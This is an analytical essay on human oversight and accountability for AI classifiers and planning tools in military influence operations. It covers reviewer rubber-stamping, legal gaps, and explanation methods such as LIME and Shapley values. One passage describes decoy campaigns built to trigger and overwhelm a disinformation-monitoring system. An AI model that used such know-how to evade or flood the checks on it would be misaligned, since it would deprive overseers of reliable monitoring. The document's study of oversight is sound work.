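An opaque score gives a reviewer neither reasons nor independent evidence, more or less by definition. But she can look beyond the score by reading the account, asking a colleague who knows the region, or requesting records from the platform. It follows only that approval based on the score alone is not oversight of the individual case. A reviewer who investigates for herself may exercise real oversight without ever learning why the model gave its score.

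### Evidence from outside the model

A reported near miss in the spring of 2026 gives this reply some support, although it involved a chatbot used in intelligence analysis rather than a classifier used in an information operation. The story originated with CNN, where Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Their account relies on unnamed sources. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says they were four people familiar with the episode and that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. Retellings in other outlets don't independently confirm the account, and they can introduce new details. Homeland Security News Wire's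 *The Data Is the Target*, for example, says the supposed components were bound for Iran, which The Indian Express does not mention.

According to The Indian Express' fuller account, a Special Operations Command analyst gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source material, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were airborne when officials took a closer look at the intelligence and found the error.

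In this account, the officials reject the finding by re-examining the intelligence, and nothing suggests that they had an explanation of the chatbot's reasoning. It is unclear how they established the error, and Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* adds that CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One human check had already failed when the analyst passed on the false finding. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other, so commanders presumably had no sign that a machine had supplied its central claim.

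Independent checking is also difficult because a reviewer who does not know what the model used may count the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst opens Leyla's flagged account, notices the evening posts and the network's phrases, and takes them as confirmation. In the earlier example, the pattern fits 900 of the 2,000 covert accounts (45%) and 3,000 of the 998,000 ordinary ones (0.3%), so covert accounts are about 150 times as likely to show it. A flagged account starts with odds of 1,800 to 9,980, or about 0.18 to 1, of being covert. If the analyst multiplies those odds by 150, she gets 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. The correct figure is 23%, because the model had already used the pattern to flag the account.

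The analyst in this case has examined the account, thought about it carefully and become far more confident than she should be. She could avoid this mistake by using evidence the model never received, such as the organisers' handout or the platform's login records. To recognise such evidence, she needs only a list of the model's inputs, which a vendor can provide much more easily than an explanation of Leyla's score. Obtaining the evidence may be harder than recognising it. NATO STO's summary urges nations to treat access to data, particularly from social media platforms, as a security concern.

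Reviewers have little evidence against which to check some outputs. If a model picks "segment 7" as the audience for a message, nobody can look up how that audience will react to a message it has not yet seen. A planner can test the message on a small group first, but otherwise she depends on the model's reasons and its record. The argument that reviewers can gather their own evidence is therefore stronger when a model identifies who runs an account than when it chooses an audience.

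### A proposed alarm for disinformation campaigns

Kosack and Krüger apply meaningful human control to a Disinformation Monitoring and Alert System, which would warn NATO and its members of a campaign early enough to prepare a response. The system is a theoretical concept, and the paper reports no prototype or trial. The proposed workflow has six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who controls it |
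|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | Web crawlers and fake-news detectors tag suspect posts, articles, images and videos on chosen topics | Software |
| 2. Background | Software collects locations, usernames, times and other metadata | Software |
| 3. Pattern recognition | Software compares the tagged items with a predefined pattern of a campaign | Operator, who can redirect the search |
| 4. Decision | The operator judges whether the match is a real campaign | Operator |
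| 5. No alert | If it is not, the workflow starts again | Software |
| 6. Alert | If it is, the system sends a warning, and people outside it take countermeasures | Software, following the operator's decision |

The pattern in stage 3 combines topics, timing, account details and possible links to hostile governments. For example, it may include an account's creation date or how soon before an election a story spreads. This makes the system vulnerable to a *decoy campaign*, in which an adversary produces material that fits the pattern without trying to persuade anyone. A decoy probably takes less effort than a real campaign because it only has to trigger an alert, and generative AI would reduce that effort further. After enough false alerts, the system would no longer be useful as a warning.

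Kosack and Krüger want the operator at stage 4 to recognise decoys by their implausible details. This is a sensible use of human judgment, and it fits the argument about causes for rejection because the operator relies on something the pattern does not measure. But a decoy that fails to fool her still takes up her time. If judging an alert takes an hour, ten decoys a day are more than one operator can handle in a shift, and an alert about a real campaign can wait unread in the queue. Implausible details may also become rarer, since the generative tools that make decoys easy to produce can make their details more plausible.

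Designers would reasonably tune the system to the languages, locations and usernames of known adversaries, which would make it more likely to miss or misclassify campaigns from elsewhere. Its data would also always lag behind events, so a sudden event, such as the death of a political leader, would be harder to classify than a long war. The operator is supposed to compensate at stage 3 by directing the search to neglected regions and subjects.

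It is hard to accept Kosack and Krüger's claim that stages 1 and 2 can run without human control and without risk to the system's security or reliability. Like any collection filter, the detectors at stage 1 can miss a whole community's posts, and the operator at stage 3 may take the lack of posts as a sign of calm. She can redirect the search only if she suspects that something is missing. A mostly accurate outlet like Entorno Diario could also go untagged. Someone would have to read a sample of the untagged material now and then, but the paper doesn't assign that task to anyone.

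The design requires operators with long experience of international relations, current politics and likely adversaries, and they need daily updates. They must also know the system's exact capabilities and weaknesses, so that they do not trust it too much. Kosack and Krüger want the operator and the system to exchange information but do not set out what the operator would see when the system reports a match. Because the pattern is predefined, the display could in principle list which parts of it an alert had matched, so that the operator would know what the system had already counted.

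### A tool for planning influence

*Making An Impact*, another paper from the 2024 symposium, by Finlayson, Hoyle and colleagues, is about running a campaign rather than detecting one. It presents IMPACT, a planning tool from TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation. The tool follows the Dutch army's three planning phases of understanding a situation, judging the options and deciding between them.

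The software searches intelligence documents through a chatbot, sorts incoming messages by subject and measures sentiment towards a chosen topic. Planners choose a desired effect and constraints such as preparation time and audience type, and the software filters a database of possible actions to match. The planners then draw a map of what they think will influence what, and the commander makes the final decision.

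In a fictitious scenario, planners want to weaken support for an adversary called Robia among part of the population of Lethovia. They select the effect "manipulate", and the software suggests an online information campaign and engagement with local leaders. It gives each suggestion a percentage that shows how well the option fits the planners' filters. A planner can trace this percentage back to her own choices, unlike the 0.93 on Leyla's account, but a hurried commander may misread it as the chance of success.

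Reviewers can inspect the map too. A green arrow means that more of one thing leads to more of another, and a red arrow means that it leads to less. In the demonstration, the planners expect the campaign to have a negative influence on the online activity of a pro-Robian influencer, but the arrow they draw from the campaign to that activity is green when it should be red. The mistake is trivial, and any reviewer could catch it because the planners' assumption is on the screen.

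For the sentiment analysis, Finlayson and colleagues say the user keeps control by providing the input and choosing which analyses to run. A planner who asks for five months of sentiment data has chosen what to analyze, but the graph would not show her if the model had mistaken sarcasm for praise. To check for that, she would need to read some of the posts the graph was based on.

The paper demonstrates IMPACT with a mock version and reports no trial with military planners. The tool's developers interviewed planning experts while choosing the filters, but the interviews did not test whether the tool improves decisions. TNO expected to complete IMPACT before the end of 2025. The paper therefore shows how one organisation would divide the work between people and software, but not whether this division would work in a busy headquarters.

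### Approval under time pressure

Any of these arrangements can deteriorate into *rubber-stamping*, which Kosack and Krüger describe as approving a machine's results because there is too little time to check them. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. A rubber-stamping reviewer may have serious doubts but be unable to act on them, so training her to be more sceptical will not help.

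Suppose the unit gives five analysts one 40-hour week to clear the 11,780 flags. That is 12,000 minutes, or about a minute per flag. At fifteen minutes each, they could properly examine 800 accounts, about 7% of the list. If the commander insists on clearing the whole list, the analysts will only have time to look at each account's score and perhaps its profile picture. The file will then record 11,780 human approvals, and the next reader will probably trust it more than a raw list of flags, although it is hardly more accurate.

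A better course would be to review 800 accounts, mark the rest as unreviewed and forbid anyone to act on those. If the 800 are a random sample of the flagged accounts, the commander can also use them to estimate the classifier's precision and decide whether to change the threshold. He would lose the appearance of complete coverage. He could also raise the threshold until the staff can review every flagged account.

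Commanders may find it hard to accept fewer reviews. Outlook India reports that some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was putting pressure on analysts to work faster. Several sources also said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. If headquarters expects faster reports because the model is faster, reviewers lose time they could use to find errors.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised the same worry about physical targeting at a hearing of the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, Military Times reported. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm, and said AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She wanted systems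 tested under realistic time pressure, including on whether operators can interrupt them and whether anyone can trace their decisions.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the commission to ask less about how autonomous a system is and more about how it fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He warned that small changes in the input to a statistical system can greatly change its output, and that it may be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

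Mysyshyn's point about the button also applies to information operations, since clicking "approve" is as little proof of oversight for a flag as it is for a strike. The time pressure is less similar. An analyst reviewing Leyla's account is usually short of time because she has so many other accounts to review, and her commander can ease this by adding staff or raising the flagging threshold. Late on the eve of an election, the pressure might be closer to that of a strike.

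Auditing afterwards matters even more for a flag than for a missile strike. A strike leaves wreckage and witnesses, so outsiders can start an inquiry without the military's help, as journalists and Amnesty International did after a strike on an Iranian school in 2026. Leyla or a journalist could find no such evidence of a wrong entry on a watch list. An inspector could rely only on whatever records the unit kept of the model version, the inputs, the threshold, the time the analyst spent and any reasons she wrote down.

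## Who answers for a wrong classification, and to whom

Suppose the unit did keep those records, and an inspector concludes from them that Leyla's entry on the watch list was a mistake. Someone should then have to explain how it happened. *Accountability* is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as disciplining an officer, cancelling a contract, cutting a budget or ordering the unit to delete the entry. An engineer who explains Leyla's score to a curious colleague is not accountable to him, because the colleague cannot impose consequences. A contractor who loses the contract without being asked to explain the mistake has not been held accountable either.

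Explanations have this role throughout the law, as Sullivan points out in his Lieber Institute post. Police officers must give the evidence for an arrest, and agencies must justify a new regulation. In the law of war, whether an act was legal often depends on whether the explanation for it is true. If an officer's explanation is essentially "the model gave 0.93", it contains little that anyone could judge true or false.

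### Five parties to one mistake

At least five parties contributed to Leyla's entry, and each has something to say in its defence.

| Party | What it decided | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Features and training method | The model did as well as promised on the test data |
| Data supplier | Which accounts to label, and how | The labels were right, and others chose how to use them |
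| Analyst | To approve the flag | The score was high and there was one minute to decide |
| Commander | Threshold, deadline and area of use | The vendor's figures were good and an analyst approved every flag |
| Ministry | Purchase, staffing and rules | The rules required human review, and the unit reported that it took place |

All of these defences could be true. While the score is opaque, the inspector cannot tell which contribution mattered most, so each party can blame another.

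If an explanation of the score showed that evening hours and shared phrases together produced Leyla's flag, the inspector could check the training data for the cause. The labels were probably sound, but the data included few volunteers from organised campaigns. To decide who is responsible for the error, the inspector would also need the contract and the test report. If the vendor warned the unit about this gap and the commander used the model in a region full of such volunteers, the commander is most responsible. If the vendor promised that the model would work on any protest movement, the vendor is.

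US policy assigns formal responsibility by rank. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for how their people use AI. Their obligations concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the rights of Americans, so an honest mistake about a foreign campaigner may not breach any of them. Still, the rule has the merit of making a specific person responsible. Its weakness is that AI can shape a decision for which one person remains formally responsible, as witnesses told the Lantos commission at a September 2026 hearing, according to Military Times. Punishing a commander for an error he had no means of detecting does not enable him to explain it.

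Responsibility for the model itself is more scattered. In R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, a commentator named Dalton asks who is to blame when someone misuses a model trained on intelligence data: the intelligence office that produced the data, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who ordered its release, or the contractor, who used it under a clause permitting "any lawful use". Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the White House memorandum calls for assurance, meaning evidence that a system is reliable and controllable, but names no office to provide it. The memorandum does give the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods, so the objection is slightly too strong, but a standard method does not settle who answers when a unit skips the test.

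### Law written for violence

The main treaty rules on protecting civilians in wars between states are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Most influence activity involves no violence, so the rules on attacks do not cover an analyst who flags Leyla or a planner who sends her neighbours an advertisement. Those rules, including the Article 57 duty to verify that a target is a military objective, would apply if somebody used the flag to choose her house for a strike.

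The first paragraph of Article 57 is broader. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations, and Sullivan reports that lawyers have understood this to demand "situational awareness at all times". He argues that a commander cannot have such awareness without knowing the information behind a recommendation. To extend this argument from physical targeting to an influence campaign, a lawyer would have to show that the campaign is a military operation under the protocol and that "spare" covers damage to reputation or beliefs. Both are uncertain, and much influence work takes place in peacetime, when this duty does not apply.

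Article 36 applies in peacetime and requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. This review is the closest thing to a check before purchase, but software that sorts social media accounts is not obviously a weapon, means or method of warfare. Even if a state did review the software, its lawyers could decide whether using it would be lawful without understanding why it gave a particular account a score of 0.93.

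American policy has a similar gap. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, as Military Times describes it, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but a model that picks an audience uses no force. The White House ordered an update within 90 days, by early September 2026, but that directive is about weapons. The joint targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish, covers what forces fire at. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

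In Europe the gap is deliberate. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of body is involved. A private contractor who runs a detector for a defence ministry is therefore outside the Act too. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, a firm that also sells its detector to a civilian election office has to meet whatever duties the Act attaches to that use. The ministry could ask to see the same paperwork, but it would have to write that into its contract, because the Act gives it no such right for the military version. Separate EU rules bind the platforms on which campaigns run.

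### The Pentagon's "traceable" principle

One American rule does apply to a classifier of accounts, because it is not limited to weapons. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). One is that AI should be *traceable*, meaning that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it operates, and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. But like the 2023 political declaration, this principle is mostly about the records around a model, and "relevant personnel" does not include Leyla.

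NATO went a little further in its first AI strategy, with a principle called "Explainability and Traceability" under which military AI should be "appropriately understandable". Sullivan complains that the revised strategy reaffirmed the principles without setting any goal for explainability.

The American principle is also departmental policy, not statute, which matters more since the Department of War (2026) issued its new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Kane and Chaudhry add that the board's authority extends to testing, and that the strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Defense One (2026) reported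 that "responsible AI" and ethical considerations are among the "blockers" the strategy is meant to remove. The strategy also requires the chief digital and AI officer to align all existing AI guidance with it.

None of this is an announced repeal. The notice adopting the principles was still on the department's website in June 2026, and the Department of the Air Force still listed the older responsible-AI documents on its site in March. But these pages are weak evidence that anyone enforces the principles. An inspector can still cite the traceable principle, but a programme manager who finds the documentation too slow can now ask a board for a waiver.

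### What Congress learns

The board cannot waive a statute, and Congress has passed several on influence operations. A 2019 law, printed with the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor* section, affirms that the Secretary of Defense may conduct clandestine operations in the information environment. It classes them as "traditional military activity", which exempts them from the covert-action procedure. Under that procedure, the president must approve a written finding, and the intelligence committees are generally notified beforehand. The Secretary must instead brief the defence committees every quarter on significant operations, including all clandestine ones, and on their legal basis and limits.

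Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has also required written notice of every new MISO plan, or change in a plan's scope, within 48 hours after its execution. The notice must describe the objectives, intended audience, tactics, people involved, expected cost and duration, and desired outcome. An annual report covers all such plans.

These duties are substantial, but neither the briefing nor the notice has to mention a model, a threshold or an error rate. Committee staff can ask about a model, but they may not know one was used. A plan that gives its intended audience as "disaffected young men" would meet the requirement even if that description was one analyst's guess about segment 7. A detector that only lists suspicious accounts probably never triggers the 48-hour notice, because nobody has begun a plan to influence anyone.

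In the 2019 law, Congress told the department to name a body to measure the impact of information operations, organisationally independent of the people who support those operations. Congress could also require an independent body to measure classification errors, which are at least as easy for a unit to overlook in its own work.

### Who should get an explanation

A superior officer can most easily get an answer because he can order tests, see classified material and discipline the people involved. He mostly needs to know how a whole batch of flags performed. But he also wants the operation to succeed, which makes him a poor final judge. Legislators are further from the operation and control its money. They need to know its purpose, audience and error rates, and who approved the plan, but not the reasons behind individual scores.

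A court would need the grounds for the individual decision. "Her account resembles the network's" would fairly describe what the model did, but a judge should ask how many innocent accounts resemble it too. In the earlier example, the answer is 3,000 out of 3,900. But someone has to bring the case first, and Leyla doesn't know her account was flagged. Even if she did, she could not rely on the White House memorandum, which expressly creates no right enforceable against the government.

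Leyla has the strongest moral claim, because she bears the harm. She also has the handout that would clear her, so asking her would be fair and would improve the unit's information. But notices to the owners of all 11,780 flagged accounts would reach 1,800 covert operators, who could work out which habits gave them away. This is a good reason not to write to everyone at once, but it doesn't justify telling nobody. An independent reviewer with access to the file could look for the evidence that Leyla would have offered, and the unit could inform her later, when the pattern no longer has operational value.

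It is harder to know what a force owes the audience of a covert campaign, since those people are not meant to know that anyone chose them. Kox, van Riemsdijk and Kerstholt (2024), in *From Exploitation to Augmentation*, from the NATO symposium on human control, distinguish two kinds of decision. In an *inference-based* decision, a person combines cues to judge what is true, such as whether a threat is present. In a *value-based* decision, a person weighs the consequences of several options according to values and preferences. Deciding whether Leyla's account is covert is inference-based, while deciding whether to exploit her neighbours' fear of losing their homes is value-based. Kox and colleagues hold that a human should ultimately make value-based decisions.

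The recipients have values of their own. Kox and colleagues describe *hypernudging*, in which software learns a person's preferences and emotional weak points and uses them to steer later choices without the person noticing. They call it manipulation because it undermines people's capacity to pursue goals they have set for themselves. Their work is a framework, not an experiment, and they say the technique has so far been used mainly in commerce. The advertising records that DiResta studied showed the sites' operators targeting regions, which is much less personal than hypernudging. SOCOM's wish to tailor messages to a particular critic is closer to what Kox and colleagues describe.

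Kox and colleagues recommend more user awareness and control, more transparent algorithms, and stronger privacy law. A government can take these measures to protect its own population from a hostile campaign, but a force that took them while running a covert campaign would defeat its own method. A man who learns that he received a message because a model judged him lonely will probably stop believing it. Explanation techniques can make a model easier to understand, but they cannot solve this problem because the campaign depends on secrecy.

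Someone therefore has to ask on the audience's behalf, before the campaign starts, whether the recipients would object if they knew how and why the force had chosen them. People who live beside a minefield would hardly mind learning that a model selected them for a warning because of where they live, but the lonely man presumably would.

### Keeping Americans out of the audience

American recipients have a protection that foreigners lack. The Pentagon may not spend money on clandestine MISO "designed to influence" the opinions of US persons, political processes in the United States, US policies, or media that US entities produce for US persons. This wording makes the ban depend on intent. If a model wrongly places an American in an Arabic-speaking audience, the mistake probably doesn't breach the ban, because nobody designed the campaign to influence her. The Principal Information Operations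 Advisor's duty to run a "rigorous risk management process" against such exposure covers the mistake instead.

Identifying US persons is difficult because the term describes a legal status, covering citizens and permanent residents, that no feature of an account records. A student from Michigan may post in Arabic from Beirut. In a hypothetical campaign aimed at 2,000,000 accounts, 40,000 of them belonging to US persons, a filter that recognises 95% of those 40,000 would still leave 2,000 in the audience. To improve the filter, the unit would need to collect more information about US persons, which creates another privacy problem.

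Even with a perfect list of recipients, the message would spread beyond them, since people share what they read. Briant (2022), in *Pentagon PSYOP Scandal Demands an Urgent Debate on Propaganda Ethics*, asks what the military would do if Western news outlets picked up posts from its covert media as authentic, and when this would become domestic interference. She also points to Canada, where the armed forces opened several investigations after reports of scandals, including influence activities aimed at Canadians.

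### Two campaigns that people chose

Briant's essay concerns a case in which the contested decisions had little to do with a classifier. In 2022 Twitter and Facebook removed two sets of accounts they suspected belonged to the US military. Some were part of campaigns dating back to 2012. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the research company Graphika analysed some of the material, and in September the Pentagon began a sweeping review of its clandestine psychological operations. Many of the fake accounts repeated truthful American messages, but others spread falsehoods, including a claim that people in Iran were harvesting the organs of dead Afghan refugees.

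The organ story would have been just as false if the operators had chosen their audience with a model that explained every selection perfectly. An inspector would want to know who wrote the story, who approved it and what evidence they had, and an account of the model's calculation could not answer those questions. The explanations that did emerge were poor training or inadequate oversight of contractors. The parties in Leyla's case could shift the blame in the same way, so a chain of people and contracts can obscure responsibility even without opaque software. Briant argues that the Pentagon "cannot be allowed to check its own homework", and wants independent researchers to be able to examine the facts. Her article is an opinion piece from the first weeks of the review, so it does not cover the review's conclusions.

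In the second campaign, which Reuters uncovered in 2024, the US military secretly disparaged a Chinese Covid vaccine in the Philippines. If its planners had used an interpretable model to find people already hesitant about vaccines, each selection could have been accurate and easy to check, and the campaign would have been better at discouraging people from protecting themselves. The decision that needed defending was to weaken a rival's standing at some risk to civilians' health. People made that decision, which was a value-based choice in Kox and colleagues' terms.

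Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment made a related point about physical targeting at the Lantos hearing. If commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, he said, the machine works within the limits they set. Explanations might still have helped in the Philippines. A list of selected people with the reason "fears side effects, cares for elderly parents" would have shown a reviewer what the campaign was exploiting. But the campaign's objective alone should have prompted that question.

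The 48-hour notice, which Congress enacted three months after the 2022 review began, suits cases like these better than any explanation technique because it requires the Pentagon to disclose a plan's objectives and audience. A legislator who read that a plan aimed to reduce trust in a vaccine could object without knowing anything about algorithms, though the campaign could already be under way by then.

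### The inspector general's findings on civilian harm

Accountability also needs an institution that records and investigates harm. The Pentagon's nearest equivalent is the civilian-harm programme it began in 2022, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported on 13 May that the department had not fully met any of the objectives by the end of the 2025 fiscal year.

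The programme was progressing until February 2025, when the inspector general rated most of its objectives as mostly complete and the rest as partially complete. Two senior officials then proposed cutting it. The Secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but people left or moved to other posts. As of September 2025, the steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Army stopped funding a data platform for recording incidents, which testers had found unusable. As a result, the department may fail to comply with a policy that federal law requires it to have. The Under Secretary for Policy rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan.

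The inspector general also had trouble getting answers. Officials refused to let the evaluators observe a committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the programme's progress, and the units themselves supplied the data in that tool. Legislators had more leverage. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader at a hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

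Some critics think the evaluation was too lenient. The Intercept (2026) reported that a former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called it a "whitewash", and Just Security relays concerns about the inspector general's political independence. The Joint Staff, by contrast, objected to its criticisms but, according to the inspector general, provided no additional evidence. In a later article based on a new report, The Intercept (2026) said the Pentagon had scrapped its database of civilian-harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. If that is right, both the assistant and anyone checking its work will have fewer past cases to draw on.

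The findings bear only indirectly on non-physical harm. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* describes itself as relevant to "non-kinetic" activity, meaning activity without physical strikes. In 2024, however, GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, found that some officials did not understand how the plan applied to such activities, including space and cyber operations. One official told the auditors that working this out was not a priority but would become more important. By February 2025, US Cyber Command had drafted its own civilian-harm instruction. The inspector general's report contains no finding about anyone wrongly placed on a watch list or misled by a covert advertisement. It does show that the department struggled to maintain a system for recording deaths and injuries although a statute required one, and no comparable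 statute requires anyone to count mistaken flags.

The inspector general's finding about terms for certainty carries over more directly. The 2022 plan required the Joint Staff to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff put standard terms in its doctrine, but the inspector general considered this insufficient. Doctrine is only advice, and nobody had set the confidence level needed to identify a target positively. The Joint Staff replied that the plan did not require that. Whichever reading of the plan is right, an analyst who writes "high confidence" beside a score of 0.93 may mean something different from what her commander understands.

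The inspector general also found no minimum standard for assessing harm, such as a list of questions every assessment should answer. For a wrong flag, one question could be whether anyone looked for evidence the model had not used. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA made a similar proposal to the Lantos commission, asking that the Pentagon's annual civilian-casualty reports include information about AI involvement. That would help investigators after a strike, but Leyla would not appear in such a report because a wrong entry on a watch list is not a casualty.

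## Explaining one decision after the fact

An inspector who obtained Leyla's file would still want to know why the detector gave her account a high score. The earlier test, in which an engineer changed her hours and phrases and watched the score, was a simple way to find out. Several published methods do this more systematically. Each produces a *post-hoc explanation*, which is an explanation of a model's output that a separate method generates afterward. Most of these methods require only the right to submit altered accounts to the detector.

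To compare them, suppose the unit tries a second detector, which flags accounts that score above 0.5. Only two features affect Leyla's score: her evening posting times and the phrases she reuses from the organisers' handout.

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Posting times only | 0.20 |
| Reused phrases only | 0.40 |
| Both, as in Leyla's real account | 0.80 |

### Fitting a simple model around one account

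The best-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply for cases close to the one being explained, such as a flagged account.

1. The engineer lists parts of the account that a person can recognise, such as a phrase or a posting habit, and marks each as present (1) or absent (0).
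2. LIME makes many altered copies of the account, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. The detector scores every copy.
4. LIME gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real account.
5. LIME fits a simple model to the weighted scores, usually a sum in which each part has its own coefficient. The coefficients are the explanation.

In mathematical form, the explanation ξ of an account *x* is

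ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the detector, *G* is a family of simple models and *g* is one candidate from it. "Argmin" means choosing the candidate that makes the total on the right smallest. The closeness weights are π, and L measures how badly the candidate reproduces the detector's scores on copies near Leyla's account. Ribeiro and colleagues use the weighted squared error, Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², where *z* is an altered copy and *z*′ is its list of ones and zeros. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity. For text, they set a maximum number of words and give any longer explanation an infinite penalty. A list short enough for an analyst to read may leave out much of what the detector did, so reducing Ω can increase L.

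Two features allow only four possible copies. If each removal halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting sum has a coefficient of 0.30 for posting times and 0.50 for reused phrases. If each removal cuts the weight to a tenth, the coefficients are 0.37 and 0.57, and if all four copies count equally, they are 0.25 and 0.45. The detector and the account stay the same and only the engineer's definition of closeness changes, so a file that records the coefficients is incomplete without that definition.

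LIME is most useful for finding crude faults in training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on religious and atheist websites collected separately. A detector trained on Twitter's archive of suspended accounts could rely on a similar accident in its data, such as the length of the operators' histories, and a few dozen explanations might reveal this before anyone acted on a flag.

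LIME can explain a decision only in terms of the parts it lists. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no list of image patches can explain. Similarly, if a detector reacted to Leyla posting within seconds of fifty other accounts, a list of her own words could not show this. LIME can also fail when the detector's behaviour is complicated even across slight variations of her account.

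Computing time could matter for a large batch. In 2016, with 5,000 copies per case, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network. At those speeds, explaining the 11,780 flags from the earlier example would take about ten hours for the forest or 82 days for the image network. Hardware has improved since then, but models have also grown.

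### Dividing a score among features

*Shapley values* come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In an explanation, the features are the players and the score is the payoff. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score rises when a given feature joins. The average of those rises is the feature's Shapley value:

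φᵢ = Σ over *S* ⊆ *N* \ {*i*} of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

*N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is a group of them that excludes feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. The factorials give the share of orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Leyla's two features can be added in either order. Adding posting times first raises the score by 0.10, from 0.10 to 0.20. Adding them second raises it by 0.40, from 0.40 to 0.80. The average is 0.25. Reused phrases add 0.30 when they come first and 0.60 when they come second, an average of 0.45. The two averages add up to 0.70, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80. For the first detector, which gave Leyla 0.93, the same calculation gives 0.39 for posting times and 0.44 for reused phrases. Averaging over both orders avoids the double counting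 in the single-feature drops of 0.73 and 0.78.

Because the Shapley values add up to the right total, the explanation can look more informative than it is. A different detector might give 0.35 for posting times alone and 0.55 for reused phrases alone, with the other two scores unchanged. Its Shapley values for Leyla would also be 0.25 and 0.45. Yet it would flag a volunteer who copies the handout and posts at noon, while the detector in the table gives her 0.40 and does not flag her. An inspector with only the two Shapley values could not tell which detector the unit was using. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that the contributions in 3,240 explanations added up to the right total, apart from rounding errors, but that this is no evidence that the explanations are stable, because the method guarantees the total.

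Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because twenty features form more than a million groups and each extra feature doubles the number. The usual software, SHAP, therefore often estimates the values. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model to altered copies much as LIME does, but with its own sampling and weighting. A faster version, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of models built from decision trees.

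Someone also has to decide what "absent" means, because an account cannot have no posting times. The software substitutes a baseline, such as the average user's hours. Leyla's evening posts may look unusual compared with the average user worldwide, but compared with the average person in her town with a day job, they look normal and contribute almost nothing. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a general requirement to be faithful is incomplete until someone specifies it for a particular use. A unit that wants to know whether its detector penalises people who work by day should use a broad baseline, such as the worldwide one, because a baseline of local day workers would hide the penalty.

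### Counterfactuals, masks and uncertainty

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have altered the outcome. For Leyla, it could be "Without the reused phrases, the detector would not have flagged this account." A commander can understand this without knowing statistics. It is true because removing the phrases lowers her score to 0.20, which anyone with access to the detector can confirm with a single query.

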